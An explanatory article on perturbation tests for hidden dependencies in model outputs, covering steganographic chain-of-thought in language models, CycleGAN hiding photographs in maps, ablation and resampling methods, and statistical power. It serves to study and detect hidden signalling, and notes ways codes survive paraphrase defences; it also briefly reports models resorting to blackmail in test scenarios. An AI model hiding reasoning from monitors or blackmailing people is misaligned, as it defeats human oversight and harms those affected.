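# Perturbation tests for hidden dependencies in model outputs

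## What a perturbation test measures

In a perturbation test, an experimenter changes a part of a machine-learning model's output that looks meaningless, passes the changed output to whatever uses it next, and measures whether the result gets worse. Researchers have run these tests on images, ordinary text and the written reasoning of language models, usually because they suspected that a model was using its output in a way that people looking at it could not see.

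A language model might handle refund requests in two steps. It first reads a customer's complaint, works out whether the customer is due a refund, and summarizes the facts in a short list. Later, it drafts the reply from that summary alone. Although nobody told the model how to format the list, it might have learned in training to number the items when a refund is due and bullet them when it isn't, and then to grant or refuse the refund based on the format. Someone checking the summaries would see accurate facts in tidy lists and no sign that they recorded a decision.

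The producer is whatever made the output, and the reader is whatever uses it next. A reader can be a second network, a student model that trains on the output, or the same model continuing its own text, as here. An incidental part of an output is a part or property that people judge to carry no relevant meaning, such as the list format here. A hidden dependency exists when the reader's later behaviour depends on an incidental part. The experiment tests whether the list format affects the reader in this way.

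The refund desk example is invented, but Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do nearly the same thing in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. The model summarised loan applications with numbered lists for English applicants and dashes for Welsh ones, then accepted or rejected each application from the summary in a separate step. Nationality determined the correct decision in this artificial dataset. A reader using only the financial facts could reach about 70% accuracy, while the trained model reached 100%.

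### The test as a difference

Let $S_{\text{orig}}$ be the reader's average score on the original outputs, and $S_{\text{edit}}$ its average score when the experimenter has changed the incidental part alone. The test measures

$$D = S_{\text{orig}} - S_{\text{edit}}$$

For the refund desk, the score could be the share of replies that reach the right decision. Suppose half the complaints deserve a refund and the replies are always right. Changing every numbered list to a bulleted one makes the reader refuse everybody, so the share falls from 100% to 50% and D is 50 points. If the reader had relied on the facts, D would be zero.

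These tests mostly go wrong when the edit changes more than the feature being tested. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) uses the same subtraction, $\delta P = P_1 - P_2$, to measure how much answer quality suffers when a second model rewords the answers. The difference alone can't distinguish a hidden dependency from a clumsy edit.

The result also depends on the choice of score. Anwar and colleagues put written reasoning through a cipher that scrambles letters but leaves digits alone. A model could still get the answers to test questions from the scrambled text about as well as before, because the digits were intact, but it became much worse at spotting planted remarks about being under evaluation. A D of zero on one score therefore doesn't rule out an effect on another. The test also requires that the experimenter can replay both versions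 to the reader, and that the effect appears before measurement ends.

There are four common ways to make the edit.

Deletion, or ablation, removes the part or replaces it with an empty placeholder. For example, deleting the list marks from a summary leaves the items as bare lines. Deletion is the easiest edit to make, but its result is often the most unusual for the reader, which may never have processed a summary without list marks.

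Noise disturbs the part being tested at random but leaves it in place. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) added faint pixel noise to maps in which an image translator had hidden photographs. The equivalent in text is stray characters. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) inserted these into a step of reasoning until they made up a third of it.

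In a paraphrase test, a second model rewords the text while keeping its meaning. This can change word choice, sentence order and layout together, but the experimenter doesn't control exactly what changes.

Resampling replaces the part with a new draw from a model or dataset that could have produced it, so each summary gets a random list format, with formats appearing in their usual proportions. Each summary still looks ordinary to the reader, but its format is no longer linked to the decision.

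### Three kinds of dependence

The refund desk depends on information coded in the incidental part. A language model can do the same in its chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer. Roger and Greenblatt call this encoded reasoning, in which the model hides relevant steps in its choice of words or phrasing and decodes them later. Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) provide a clear case in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*. Their model had learned to track a flipped coin in code that a monitor did not catch. When they filled in the reasoning with fixed code values, regardless of how the coin had landed, accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

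A reader can also depend on the presence of extra tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The model does another round of computation for each token, so a longer text allows more computation before the answer, even if the text is meaningless. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) placed filler such as a fixed list of animal names before the answer and found gains of up to 13 percentage points across 13 frontier models and three synthetic tasks. The filler was the same for every problem, so it could not have contained information about any of them.

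Deleting a sentence removes both the information it encodes and its tokens, so a drop in score could come from losing either. Roger and Greenblatt controlled for this. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to open its answers with one of 18 introductory sentences, each standing for an election year that the model needed for the next step, and accuracy rose. Another copy, trained to open with one of the same sentences picked at random, did no better than a model that answered straight away, so the gain came from the encoded year rather than the extra tokens.

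A perturbation test can also detect dependence on familiar style. Von Recum and colleagues interrupted reasoning models partway through a problem, had another model reword the reasoning so far, and let the original model continue. They compared 100 of the rewordings with the originals by hand to check that the content had survived. The rewording did, however, remove much of the hesitation. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" normally make up about 15% of sentences, but they made up under 8% of what the models wrote after the rewording. In some models the reasoning also became about 60% shorter, and accuracy fell more consistently than under any other edit in the study, including the insertion of false facts. The hesitant tone had probably been prompting useful rechecking, rather than carrying a hidden code.

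All three count as hidden dependencies under the definition above, but only coded information carries a message that a human reader would miss, which is what safety researchers mostly worry about. The other two matter partly because they can be mistaken for it. The boundaries between the three are also blurry. Baherwani and colleagues found that word-list fillers lowered the multiplication accuracy of one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, from about 90% to nearly zero. The model had started writing at length instead of giving short answers, so the filler was acting as a cue for how to behave.

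### False alarms

A false alarm is a result that indicates a hidden dependency where there is none. One source is the off-distribution edit, which gives the model text unlike anything it normally processes. Von Recum and colleagues replaced a step of mathematical reasoning with an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. The models usually detected the change, returned to the problem and solved it correctly, but each wrote at least 50% more on average. Under a tight length limit, some of those correct answers would have become wrong ones, and a careless experimenter could have concluded that the missing step contained hidden information.

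If removing expressions of doubt from a text hurts a reader's performance, the reader may have been using those expressions, or any equally unfamiliar rewrite might have hurt it just as much. Only the first would be a real dependence on style. The two are hard to distinguish, but testing a rewrite that is equally unfamiliar and keeps the doubt would help.

The other source is damage to meaning. Anwar and colleagues reworded their loan summaries with a mild prompt and then with an aggressive one, which instructed the model to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while keeping the content. The aggressive rewording still changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of $18,742, and "12 years" to "a decade and a half". A judge model found damaged content in 12% of the summaries that used the list code under the aggressive prompt, compared with 4% under the mild one.

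They also measured how this affects a reader by running the aggressive prompt on 2,000 summaries that had no code in them. Overall accuracy fell by only three points, but accuracy on the applications that deserved rejection fell from 67% to 59% because the vaguer wording left out the bad news. A small positive D is therefore weak evidence of a code, since the edit can lower accuracy on some cases by eight points when nothing is hidden. Running the edit on outputs known to be clean at least gives an estimate of this loss.

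### Misses

A miss is a test that shows no effect even though a hidden dependency exists. The most obvious cause is an edit that leaves the code intact. In Anwar and colleagues' experiment, the reader of the list code still scored 96% after the mild rewording. D was only 4 points, even though the reader relied on the code for everything it scored above the 70% available from the finances. The aggressive rewording lowered the score to 74% but damaged the content, as already described.

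An edit can change every numbered list and still leave the hidden code readable. If the rewording model turns all numbered lists into lettered ones and leaves the bullets alone, the list style still distinguishes yes from no, and a reader that adapts will recover the answer. Resampling also fails if the producer can still see the complaint when it regenerates the summary, because it will number the items again. No faithful rewording can remove a code carried by the meaning, such as which facts the summary presents favorably.

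A test can also miss a dependency when the output carries the same information in more than one place. The regularity that leads the refund model to number its list might also lead it to write "the customer" in one case and "the client" in the other. If the test flattens the lists, the reader can still use the nouns. In written reasoning, the second copy may appear only after the edit. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that reasoning models often regenerate an idea later in the text when someone removes it, so a single deletion shows little effect, however much the idea matters. They therefore redraw the text repeatedly until the idea stays away, and only then measure the difference.

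Unnatural edits can also make a test miss a dependency. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text itself at that point, and off-policy otherwise. In scenarios where models tended to resort to blackmail, they inserted sentences meant to discourage it. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts had almost no effect, while on-policy sentences with similar content sometimes eliminated the blackmail. The models seem to have ignored or overwritten the off-policy text.

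### How many problems a test needs

The remaining cause of misses is a small sample, and here the size of the trouble is a matter of calculation. Suppose the reader answers 1,500 problems with the original outputs and another 1,500 with edited ones, and gets about 80% right. The standard error of one such percentage, its typical distance from the true value through chance alone, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1500}} \approx 1.03 \text{ points}$$

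The standard error of the difference D between the two arms is $\sqrt{1.03^2 + 1.03^2} \approx 1.46$ points. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no dependency, D is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.9 points. But a dependency of exactly 2.9 points would be detected only half the time. Power is the probability that a test detects a dependency of a given size. The true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or about 4 points, for the test to reach the customary 80% power.

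The same test can't reliably detect small dependencies. It would detect one worth 2 points a little over a quarter of the time. Detecting one worth 1 point with 80% power would take about 25,000 problems in each arm.

Some ways of gaining precision are easier than adding problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both arms the same problems and analysing the difference problem by problem, since a hard problem tends to be hard in both. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, the standard error here drops from 1.46 to 1.03 points and the detectable effect from about 4 points to about 3. Sampling several answers to each problem and averaging their scores also helps. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025)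 reports that the randomness in a model's answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over answers can reveal differences several times smaller.

In a paraphrase test, counting ten rewordings of one problem as ten independent problems makes the standard error too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. With standard errors understated by that much, a nominal 5% test would raise a false alarm 24 to 43% of the time.

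Two other safeguards from the same work apply directly. A null test compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions, so any "effect" must be noise. In an equivalence test, the experimenter decides in advance how large a difference would be negligible, then checks whether the data can rule out anything larger. With 1,500 separate problems in each arm, a measured D of zero still has a 95% interval that extends nearly 3 points on either side.

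## Noise tests on image translators, 2017 to 2023

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, a system for translating images of one kind into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps. It was designed to learn from a set of photographs and a separate set of maps, without matching pairs. Parts of the photographs turned out to be hidden in the maps it produced, and researchers spent the next several years working out how to detect and stop this.

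The system has two translators. F turns a photograph x into a map Fx, and G turns a map y into a photograph Gy. Each translator trains against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. This makes the maps look realistic, but it doesn't make them maps of the right place, since F could give every photograph a convincing map of somewhere else. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, based on the idea that a sentence translated from English into French and back should come out unchanged. This is the cycle-consistency loss:

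$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|GFx - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\,\|FGy - y\|_1$$

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute pixel differences between two images, and E stands for the average over the training images. Zhu and colleagues multiplied this loss by ten before adding it to the realism losses.

### Why the cycle loss rewards hiding

A map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so many different photographs have the same correct map. If F drew only what belongs on a map, G would have to fill in the rest, and every error would add to the loss. F can encode the missing details by shifting pixel values by a level or two, which is too faint for the discriminator to detect. If F drew the trees visibly, the discriminator would learn to classify such maps as fakes. F and G train together on the same loss, so G learns to decode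 the shifts while F learns to encode them.

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the size Zhu and colleagues used, has plenty of room for a hidden message of this kind. It consists of 196,608 numbers, and hiding one bit in each would store about 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

Zhu and colleagues had described CycleGAN as a pair of autoencoders, networks that compress an image into an intermediate form and then rebuild it. In CycleGAN, the intermediate form is the translated image. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine-learning results, classifies the outcome as collusion between networks that satisfies the objective without doing the intended task.

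### Noise on the maps

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then tried it on new photographs. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map was plain grey there, yet the photograph that G rebuilt from it had the dots in the right places. The researchers saw the same effect with nearly every photograph and with other datasets. When they boosted the local contrast of a generated map, they found a fine texture in its apparently flat areas that a genuine map lacked.

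To find out how G was using that texture, they added random noise z to the map and measured how much the rebuilt photograph changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\|G(Fx + z) - GFx\|_1$$

They averaged V over 50 photographs while varying the noise's strength ε and its spatial correlation σ, which is how far neighbouring pixels shift together. V came close to its maximum once ε reached 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, a change too small for anyone looking at the map to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail to save space, also destroyed the reconstruction.

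Noisy maps are off-distribution for G, so a high V might only mean that G performs badly on any unfamiliar map. Varying the correlation controls for this, because smooth noise should then do about as much damage as grainy noise of the same strength. Instead, V quickly fell to its minimum once σ reached 2. G still worked under broad, gentle shifts in brightness but failed when neighbouring pixels changed independently, so it must have relied mostly on very fine detail. The visible map, with its large flat shapes, is nearly all coarse detail. The control does not rule out that G was oversensitive to fine grain for some reason unrelated to any message.

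V has a further limit, because it compares the new reconstruction with the old one instead of with the photograph. The actual loss of accuracy is

$$\|G(Fx + z) - x\|_1 - \|GFx - x\|_1$$

By the triangle inequality this can't exceed V, but it can be much smaller. In CycleGAN the two are close because the undisturbed reconstruction is nearly identical to the photograph. V measures only how much the output changed. It would also be high for a network that turned any slight disturbance into random speckle, and it doesn't show whether the lost signal had described roofs, trees or nothing.

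### Two added trees

Chu and colleagues got better evidence about content by writing a message instead of destroying one. They edited a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, ran the photograph through F, and subtracted the original map from the new one to get Δ′, the change the tree had made to the map. They repeated the edit with a tree in a different place to get Δ″, then added both changes to the original map. From the result, G rebuilt the field with both trees and no unexpected artefacts.

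For small changes like these, G behaved almost linearly:

$$G(Fx + \Delta' + \Delta'') \approx GFx + dG\,\Delta' + dG\,\Delta''$$

Here dG is the derivative of G at the original map, so each change adds its own tree and the two hardly interfere. But the code was not universal. Adding Δ′ to the map of a different scene didn't always produce a tree, and sometimes G produced artefacts.

The change also extended far beyond the tree's position on the map, which suggested that F spread the information widely. But when Chu and colleagues masked the distant pixels, the tree still appeared. The changes to those pixels may have encoded the tree a second time, or they may have been a side effect that did not affect G's output.

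Chu and colleagues connected this to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes crafted to make a network produce a wrong output chosen by the attacker. They picked a target photograph x\* and an unrelated map, then adjusted the map step by step to minimise ‖Gy − x\*‖. This worked with almost any starting map, and the finished map looked unchanged to the eye. The quantity they minimised has the same form as the cycle loss ‖GFx − x‖, so training CycleGAN amounts to training F to attack G. G also trains during this process, whereas the target network in an ordinary attack stays fixed. The changes needed to control G shrank as training went on, so G was becoming easier to attack.

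This helps explain the extreme sensitivity, since training had rewarded G for amplifying faint signals. An attacker could also exploit that sensitivity. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, where F could store the extra information openly.

### Separating sensitivity from dependence

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) built a more specific test in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*. One of their datasets paired frames from the video game GTA V with segmentation maps, which are flat-coloured drawings where each colour stands for a class of object, such as road or building. In one example, CycleGAN coloured a car as buildings and trees, then rebuilt the car perfectly from that incorrect map.

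A genuine segmentation map uses only a fixed palette. Bashkirova and colleagues could therefore replace every pixel with the nearest palette colour, written ⌊Fx⌋, which wipes out faint signals and leaves something that still looks like a normal map. They called the resulting measure reconstruction honesty:

$$RH = \text{average of } \|G(\lfloor Fx \rfloor) - x\| - \|GFx - x\|$$

This is the difference D, calculated from errors instead of correct answers, so a larger value means more dependence on what the rounding removed. Rounding is a fairer edit than noise because the rounded image is closer to what G is supposed to read. It is still imperfect because it can also move a visible boundary where F produced an in-between colour.

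Plain CycleGAN had a gap of 27.4 on the game frames and 21.8 on aerial photographs and maps. Bashkirova and colleagues also measured sensitivity to noise, much as Chu and colleagues had, and the two measures didn't always agree. MUNIT, another translator, had a gap of only 2.5 on the game frames after they added a cycle loss to it, well within its spread of 8.9. But its noise sensitivity was more than half of CycleGAN's, so the noise test alone would have made it look as if MUNIT relied heavily on hidden signals.

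The researchers also ran the noise test in the opposite direction, from segmentation map to game frame and back. A frame can hold all the information in the map, so the translator doesn't need to hide any. For CycleGAN and MUNIT, the error grew in proportion to the noise in this direction, whereas from frame to map and back it rose sharply and then levelled off. UNIT, the third system tested, was highly sensitive to noise in both directions. Its sensitivity from map to frame and back looks like a false alarm, or at least something that the need to hide detail doesn't explain.

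Bashkirova and colleagues tried two defences. The first adds noise to the map during training, before it enters G, so that a faint signal no longer helps the reconstruction. The second adds a "guess" discriminator, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and learns to identify the reconstruction.

On the game frames, training with noise reduced the honesty gap from 27.4 to 9.2, and the guess discriminator reduced it to 11.4. Neither seems to have harmed the translations, since average accuracy across object classes rose from 22.6% to about 24%, though a system trained on matched pairs reached 40.4%. The reconstructions lost details such as road texture, which a map could not have supplied without hidden information. With the guess discriminator, some road markings still appeared in the reconstructions.

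These gains can't be credited entirely to the defences, because the defended models also trained with weaker cycle losses. On the game frames, plain CycleGAN used weights of 10 in both directions, while the model trained with noise used 5 and 3, and the one with the guess discriminator used 1.5 and 1. Lower weights reduce the penalty for poor reconstruction, which reduces the training pressure on F to hide information. Bashkirova and colleagues report that lower weights without a defence gave unreliable translations, but they give no honesty score for that case. The aerial photographs allow a cleaner comparison, since the plain and noise-trained models both used weights of 10. The gap there fell from 21.8 to 12.3 with noise, leaving over half of it.

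Noise sensitivity is also a poor way to judge a model trained with noise, because the test uses the same kind of perturbation as the training. On the aerial photographs, the guess discriminator cut the honesty gap by about two thirds but lowered noise sensitivity by only 6%. A user who measured only noise sensitivity would have concluded that the defence had hardly worked.

### Three ways to clean a cell image

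In the map example, the hidden signal carried detail that did not belong in the translated image. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, found that CycleGAN's hidden signal could also carry content that should have been visible. They wanted synthetic microscope images of cell nuclei for training StarDist, a network that finds and outlines nuclei. F turned a mask, a drawing of white ellipses, into a microscope image, and G turned the image back into a mask. In one severe case the image showed only one nucleus, but G still recovered almost the entire mask.

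The discriminator only scores whether an image looks real, and a real image can contain few nuclei, so leaving some nuclei out carries little penalty. But StarDist can't decode the hidden signal, and it was trained on each image paired with the mask that G had recovered from it. Those masks marked nuclei that weren't visible in the images.

Utz and colleagues compared three ways of cleaning the image before passing it to G during training. Their own method was a frequency filter, which splits the image into coarse and fine patterns, as JPEG does, and removes the finest half. The other two were a pretrained denoising network and random noise. They applied the filter and the denoiser only when calculating the cycle loss, so the discriminator still received the unaltered image.

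The table gives StarDist's F1 score on real microscope images, as a percentage. The score falls when StarDist marks nuclei that aren't there or misses real ones. The scores are averaged over three runs and use the stricter of two thresholds for how closely an outline must match.

| Cleaning method in Utz and colleagues | F1, varied cells | F1, uniform cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 77.3 |
| Frequency filter | 67.4 | 85.7 |
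| Denoising network | 62.4 | 82.6 |
| Random noise | 44.5 | 61.1 |

With the frequency filter, Utz and colleagues saw no remaining hidden signal, and the recovered masks closely matched the images. The filter also erased real detail, such as small bright spots inside the nuclei, but G can draw an outline without it. On the varied cells, the share of correct StarDist detections rose from 49.9% to 85.6%.

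The denoising network removed only part of the signal, and some recovered masks still contained nuclei that the image lacked. It also requires running a second neural network, whereas the filter takes little compute. At the looser threshold, the two scored nearly the same on the varied cells, with 74.7 for the denoising network and 74.0 for the filter.

Random noise removed the signal, but the images matched the original masks least closely and had less realistic texture. Training also became unstable. The score of 44.5 has a standard deviation of 36 across three runs, about what two decent runs and one collapsed run would produce. Three runs are too few to estimate how often training collapses. The F1 scores also measure how useful each defence was, not how much information had been hidden.

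All three methods are meant to block the hidden signal. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead gives it a legitimate route, much like the fourth channel that Chu and colleagues had proposed. It separates out features with no counterpart in the other kind of image, such as place names on a map, and passes them directly to the second translator. It also adds noise of strength 0.01 to the image so that the signal can no longer be hidden there.

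Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to stop translators from adding false features to images. They trained CycleGAN and StegoGAN on healthy brain scans of one type and a mixture of healthy and tumorous scans of another. In the test scans, CycleGAN added false tumours to about 22 of every 10,000 pixels, and StegoGAN to about one. StegoGAN's users have to set how readily it treats a feature as having no counterpart in the other type of image, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is partly subjective.

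### Pictures made during reasoning

Some newer models work through a problem in both words and pictures, producing a sketch or an edited image and then continuing from it. These pictures could in principle carry a hidden signal, as CycleGAN's maps did. Researchers have started to perturb them, though mainly to find out whether the models use the pictures at all.

In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, write a hint describing a picture that would help it answer a question. A separate image generator then drew the picture. Keeping the hint fixed, they gave the model either no extra picture, a second copy of the original image as a control, or the generated picture. On VSTAR, a test of finding small objects in large images, accuracy was 60.2% with no extra picture, 58.6% with the copy and 49.7% with the generated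 picture.

An extra image by itself therefore lowered the score by at most a point or two, and the other nine points of loss (95% interval 2.6 to 14.7) came from what the generated picture showed. On two other benchmarks, the difference between the hint alone and the hint with a generated picture was too small to distinguish from zero. The generated pictures often changed or omitted the object in question, so their visible content misled the model.

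In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,200 visual problems. The models could ask an external program for edits such as highlighting an object or drawing a line. In the corrupted condition, the program returned a natural-looking picture with wrong but relevant content. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.9 to 4.5 points, depending on the model, but the average drop in three-dimensional scenes was about 14 points.

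The overall drop was small, but between 33% and 54% of the answers changed. Some would have changed anyway, because a model can answer differently on a second attempt, and many changes just replaced one wrong answer with another. Yan and colleagues also found that a model can depend on a picture that doesn't help it. GPT-5.5 scored 48.0% when it planned its edits without seeing them carried out, 44.6% with correct pictures and 42.3% with corrupted ones.

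An outside program drew these pictures, so the model had little opportunity to hide a faint signal in them. The same is true of the systems in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), where the pictures are enlarged crops of the original image. A model that draws its own pictures and then reads them would be a closer parallel to CycleGAN.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such a model in *VBVR-Pro*. They trained SenseNova-U1 on puzzles such as mazes and block rotations, which it solves by alternating text with pictures, and then interfered with the intermediate steps. Its normal score was 0.638 out of 1. Removing the intermediate text lowered the score to 0.533, and contradicting the text, for example by changing "left" to "right", lowered it to 0.530. Adding strong noise to the intermediate pictures lowered the score to 0.190, and removing the pictures lowered it to 0.099.

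Part of each drop probably comes from giving the model unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues also trained a version with meaningless placeholders instead of intermediate text, and it scored 0.629, almost as well as the original. The text therefore adds very little if the model is trained without it, although removing it from a model trained with it lowered the score by about 0.1. The pictures seem to matter more, since a version trained with one picture instead of the whole sequence scored only 0.527.

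The noise in this experiment was strong enough to ruin both the visible drawing and anything hidden in it, so the result can't show which of the two the model had been using. Chu and colleagues could distinguish them because their noise was too faint to see and they compared it with smooth noise of the same strength. The equivalent test on SenseNova-U1 would add three brightness levels of grainy noise to its pictures, then three levels of smooth noise, and compare the scores.

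## From deletion to random replacement, 2018 to 2022

Researchers studying image classifiers had the same trouble telling lost information apart from unfamiliar input. To find out which pixels a classifier uses, they blanked out the ones that seemed important and measured how far its accuracy fell. The images came from a camera instead of another model, but the classifier is still a reader, and the fall in accuracy is the difference D.

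Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how misleading a fall in accuracy after deleting pixels can be. They used ResNet-50, a standard network that correctly classifies 76.68% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels was enough to identify most objects, so most of the original fall came from showing the network images unlike those it was trained on.

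### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned this into ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a benchmark for methods that rank pixels by importance. The experimenter blanks out the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the result and measures its accuracy. Removing pixels by a good ranking should lower accuracy faster than removing them at random. Three popular ranking methods had seemed to work in ordinary deletion tests, but after retraining they did no better than random and often worse. The benchmark requires a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 modified datasets.

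Retraining removes the off-distribution objection, because the new network has learned from images with the same gaps. It also changes the question, because the new network may use different information from the old one. Hooker and colleagues' own artificial example illustrates this, although they used it to argue for retraining. Each data point x consists of 16 numbers:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

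The model has to tell whether z is positive. The vector a is zero for 12 of the 16 numbers, so only four contain z. All 16 also contain a random disturbance η, in amounts set by d, and a little noise ε. When Hooker and colleagues deleted the 12 numbers without z first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began deleting the other four.

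They took the early fall as a failure of the test without retraining. But the formula implies that the original model was using those 12 numbers. The disturbance is typically ten times as large as the signal, and a model can estimate it from the 12 numbers and subtract it from the other four. Deleting some of the 12 spoils the subtraction, but a retrained model can do it with whichever numbers remain. So the deletion test had detected a real dependency, and retraining showed only that a model could work without the deleted numbers.

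The same misleading result would occur in the refund desk example. If an experimenter strips the list marks from every summary and trains a new reader, that reader will learn to decide from the facts, and D will be zero even if the old reader used only the format. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original one, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as measuring the key features of a dataset more than those of a particular model.

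Redundant information can hide a dependency from this test too, so Hooker and colleagues delete pixels in stages and look for a sudden drop in accuracy. Retraining is still the right way to test whether a signal is dispensable, and researchers later retrained language models on reworded reasoning for that purpose.

### Replacements from a conditional model

To learn which parts of the input an existing model uses, the experimenter has to leave the model unchanged and make the edited input look ordinary. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) did this with a conditional model, which fills in a missing part of the input using the rest. It used an inpainting network to fill gaps in photographs with plausible background, and BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, to fill gaps in film reviews.

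They also stated a null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject. "This part has no effect" would not do, because changing any input to a neural network changes its output at least slightly, so that claim is always false. Their null hypothesis is that the network's score on the original input is no higher than one would expect if the part were a random draw from the conditional model. The full procedure, which they call the Interpretability Randomization Test, works as follows:

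1. Run the network on the original input and record a score t, such as its confidence in the class it chose.
2. Remove one part and have the conditional model fill the gap K separate times.
3. Run the network on each filled-in version and record the scores.
4. Count the versions that score at least t, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of versions scoring at least } t}{K + 1}$$

5. Repeat for every part of interest, then correct for having tested many parts.

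The same calculation works for a batch of refund decisions. Suppose the refund desk gets 18 of 20 decisions right. An experimenter shuffles the 20 list formats among the summaries 19 times, and the reader decides all 20 cases after each shuffle. If the shuffled scores range from 6 to 14, none reaches 18, and p is (1 + 0)/(19 + 1) = 0.05. If one shuffle had scored 18, p would be 0.10. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the original arrangement, so p can never be zero.

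Burns and colleagues test one input at a time. This would fail for a code with only two values, such as a choice between two formats, because about half the random draws would give a summary the format it already had. Those draws would tie with the original score, so the p-value would be around 0.5 however much the reader relied on the format. Shuffling the formats across many summaries avoids this.

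The correction in the last step controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flagged parts that are false alarms. It sorts the p-values of N parts from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the i-th value is at most iα/N, where α is the tolerated share. It then flags the first i parts. Burns and colleagues set α to 20% and tried the test on artificial data where they knew which inputs mattered. For a neural network with independent inputs, the test found 98% of the important inputs, and 14% of its flags were false. With correlated inputs, it found 72% of them, and 13% of its flags were false.

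It did much worse on a model in which an input counts only if its partner also passes a threshold, finding 39% of the important inputs when they were independent and none when they were correlated. The number of draws is probably part of the reason. With 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and with 100 inputs, the correction can't flag any of them unless at least five reach that minimum.

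Thousands of draws from an inpainting network would take too long, so Burns and colleagues also designed a one-shot version with a single replacement per part. It records the original score minus the new one. For a part that doesn't matter, this difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative differences can be used to estimate how many large positive ones are due to chance. If 20 parts have differences above some threshold and three have differences at least as far below zero, the estimated share of false alarms is (1 + 3)/20, or 20%. The strict guarantee on false alarms requires independent parts or scores. In the simulations, the one-shot test exceeded the 20% limit only once, at 21.2%.

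All of these guarantees depend on the conditional model. The classifier was 97% confident that one photograph showed an airship. When the inpainting network painted over the airship, confidence fell to 5%. When it painted over a patch of empty sky, the result looked unrealistic, confidence fell to 81%, and the test flagged the sky as important. The correction can't prevent this kind of false alarm, because the drop came from a bad replacement rather than from chance. An experimenter can at least spot the problem by looking at the replacement.

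A very good conditional model causes the opposite problem. If the choice between "the customer" and "the client" also reflects the refund decision, a model that has learned this pattern will use the noun to restore the original list format, and the test will detect nothing. Drawing the format independently of the noun would break the link, but would also produce combinations the reader has never seen.

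### Messages between agents

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed why it isn't enough to check whether the incidental part is correlated with something important, although this is easier than editing it. They trained pairs of agents to play simple games in which each agent's payoff depended on both agents' actions. Before acting, the agents could send each other a symbol without a penalty. The payoffs changed at random every round, and both agents could see them.

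Lowe and colleagues found that one agent's symbols came to predict its own next action, which they call positive signalling. They measured this with mutual information, which is zero when the symbol gives no information about the action. In games with two actions, the mutual information was about 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random symbols. Positive listening requires that the message also change what the receiver does.

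To test whether the receiver was listening, they gave it each possible symbol in turn, kept the game the same, and measured how its choice of action changed. The result was within 2% of the value for no effect in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. Listening would have helped the receivers little, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs as from the symbols.

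Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents with every symbol replaced by a random one before it arrived, so the messages couldn't help. The senders' symbols still predicted their actions just as well, because the network used the same internal layers to choose both. Those layers learned to separate situations by the best action, and the symbols came to reflect that distinction as a side effect. When separate networks chose the action and the symbol, the mutual information fell to 0.03.

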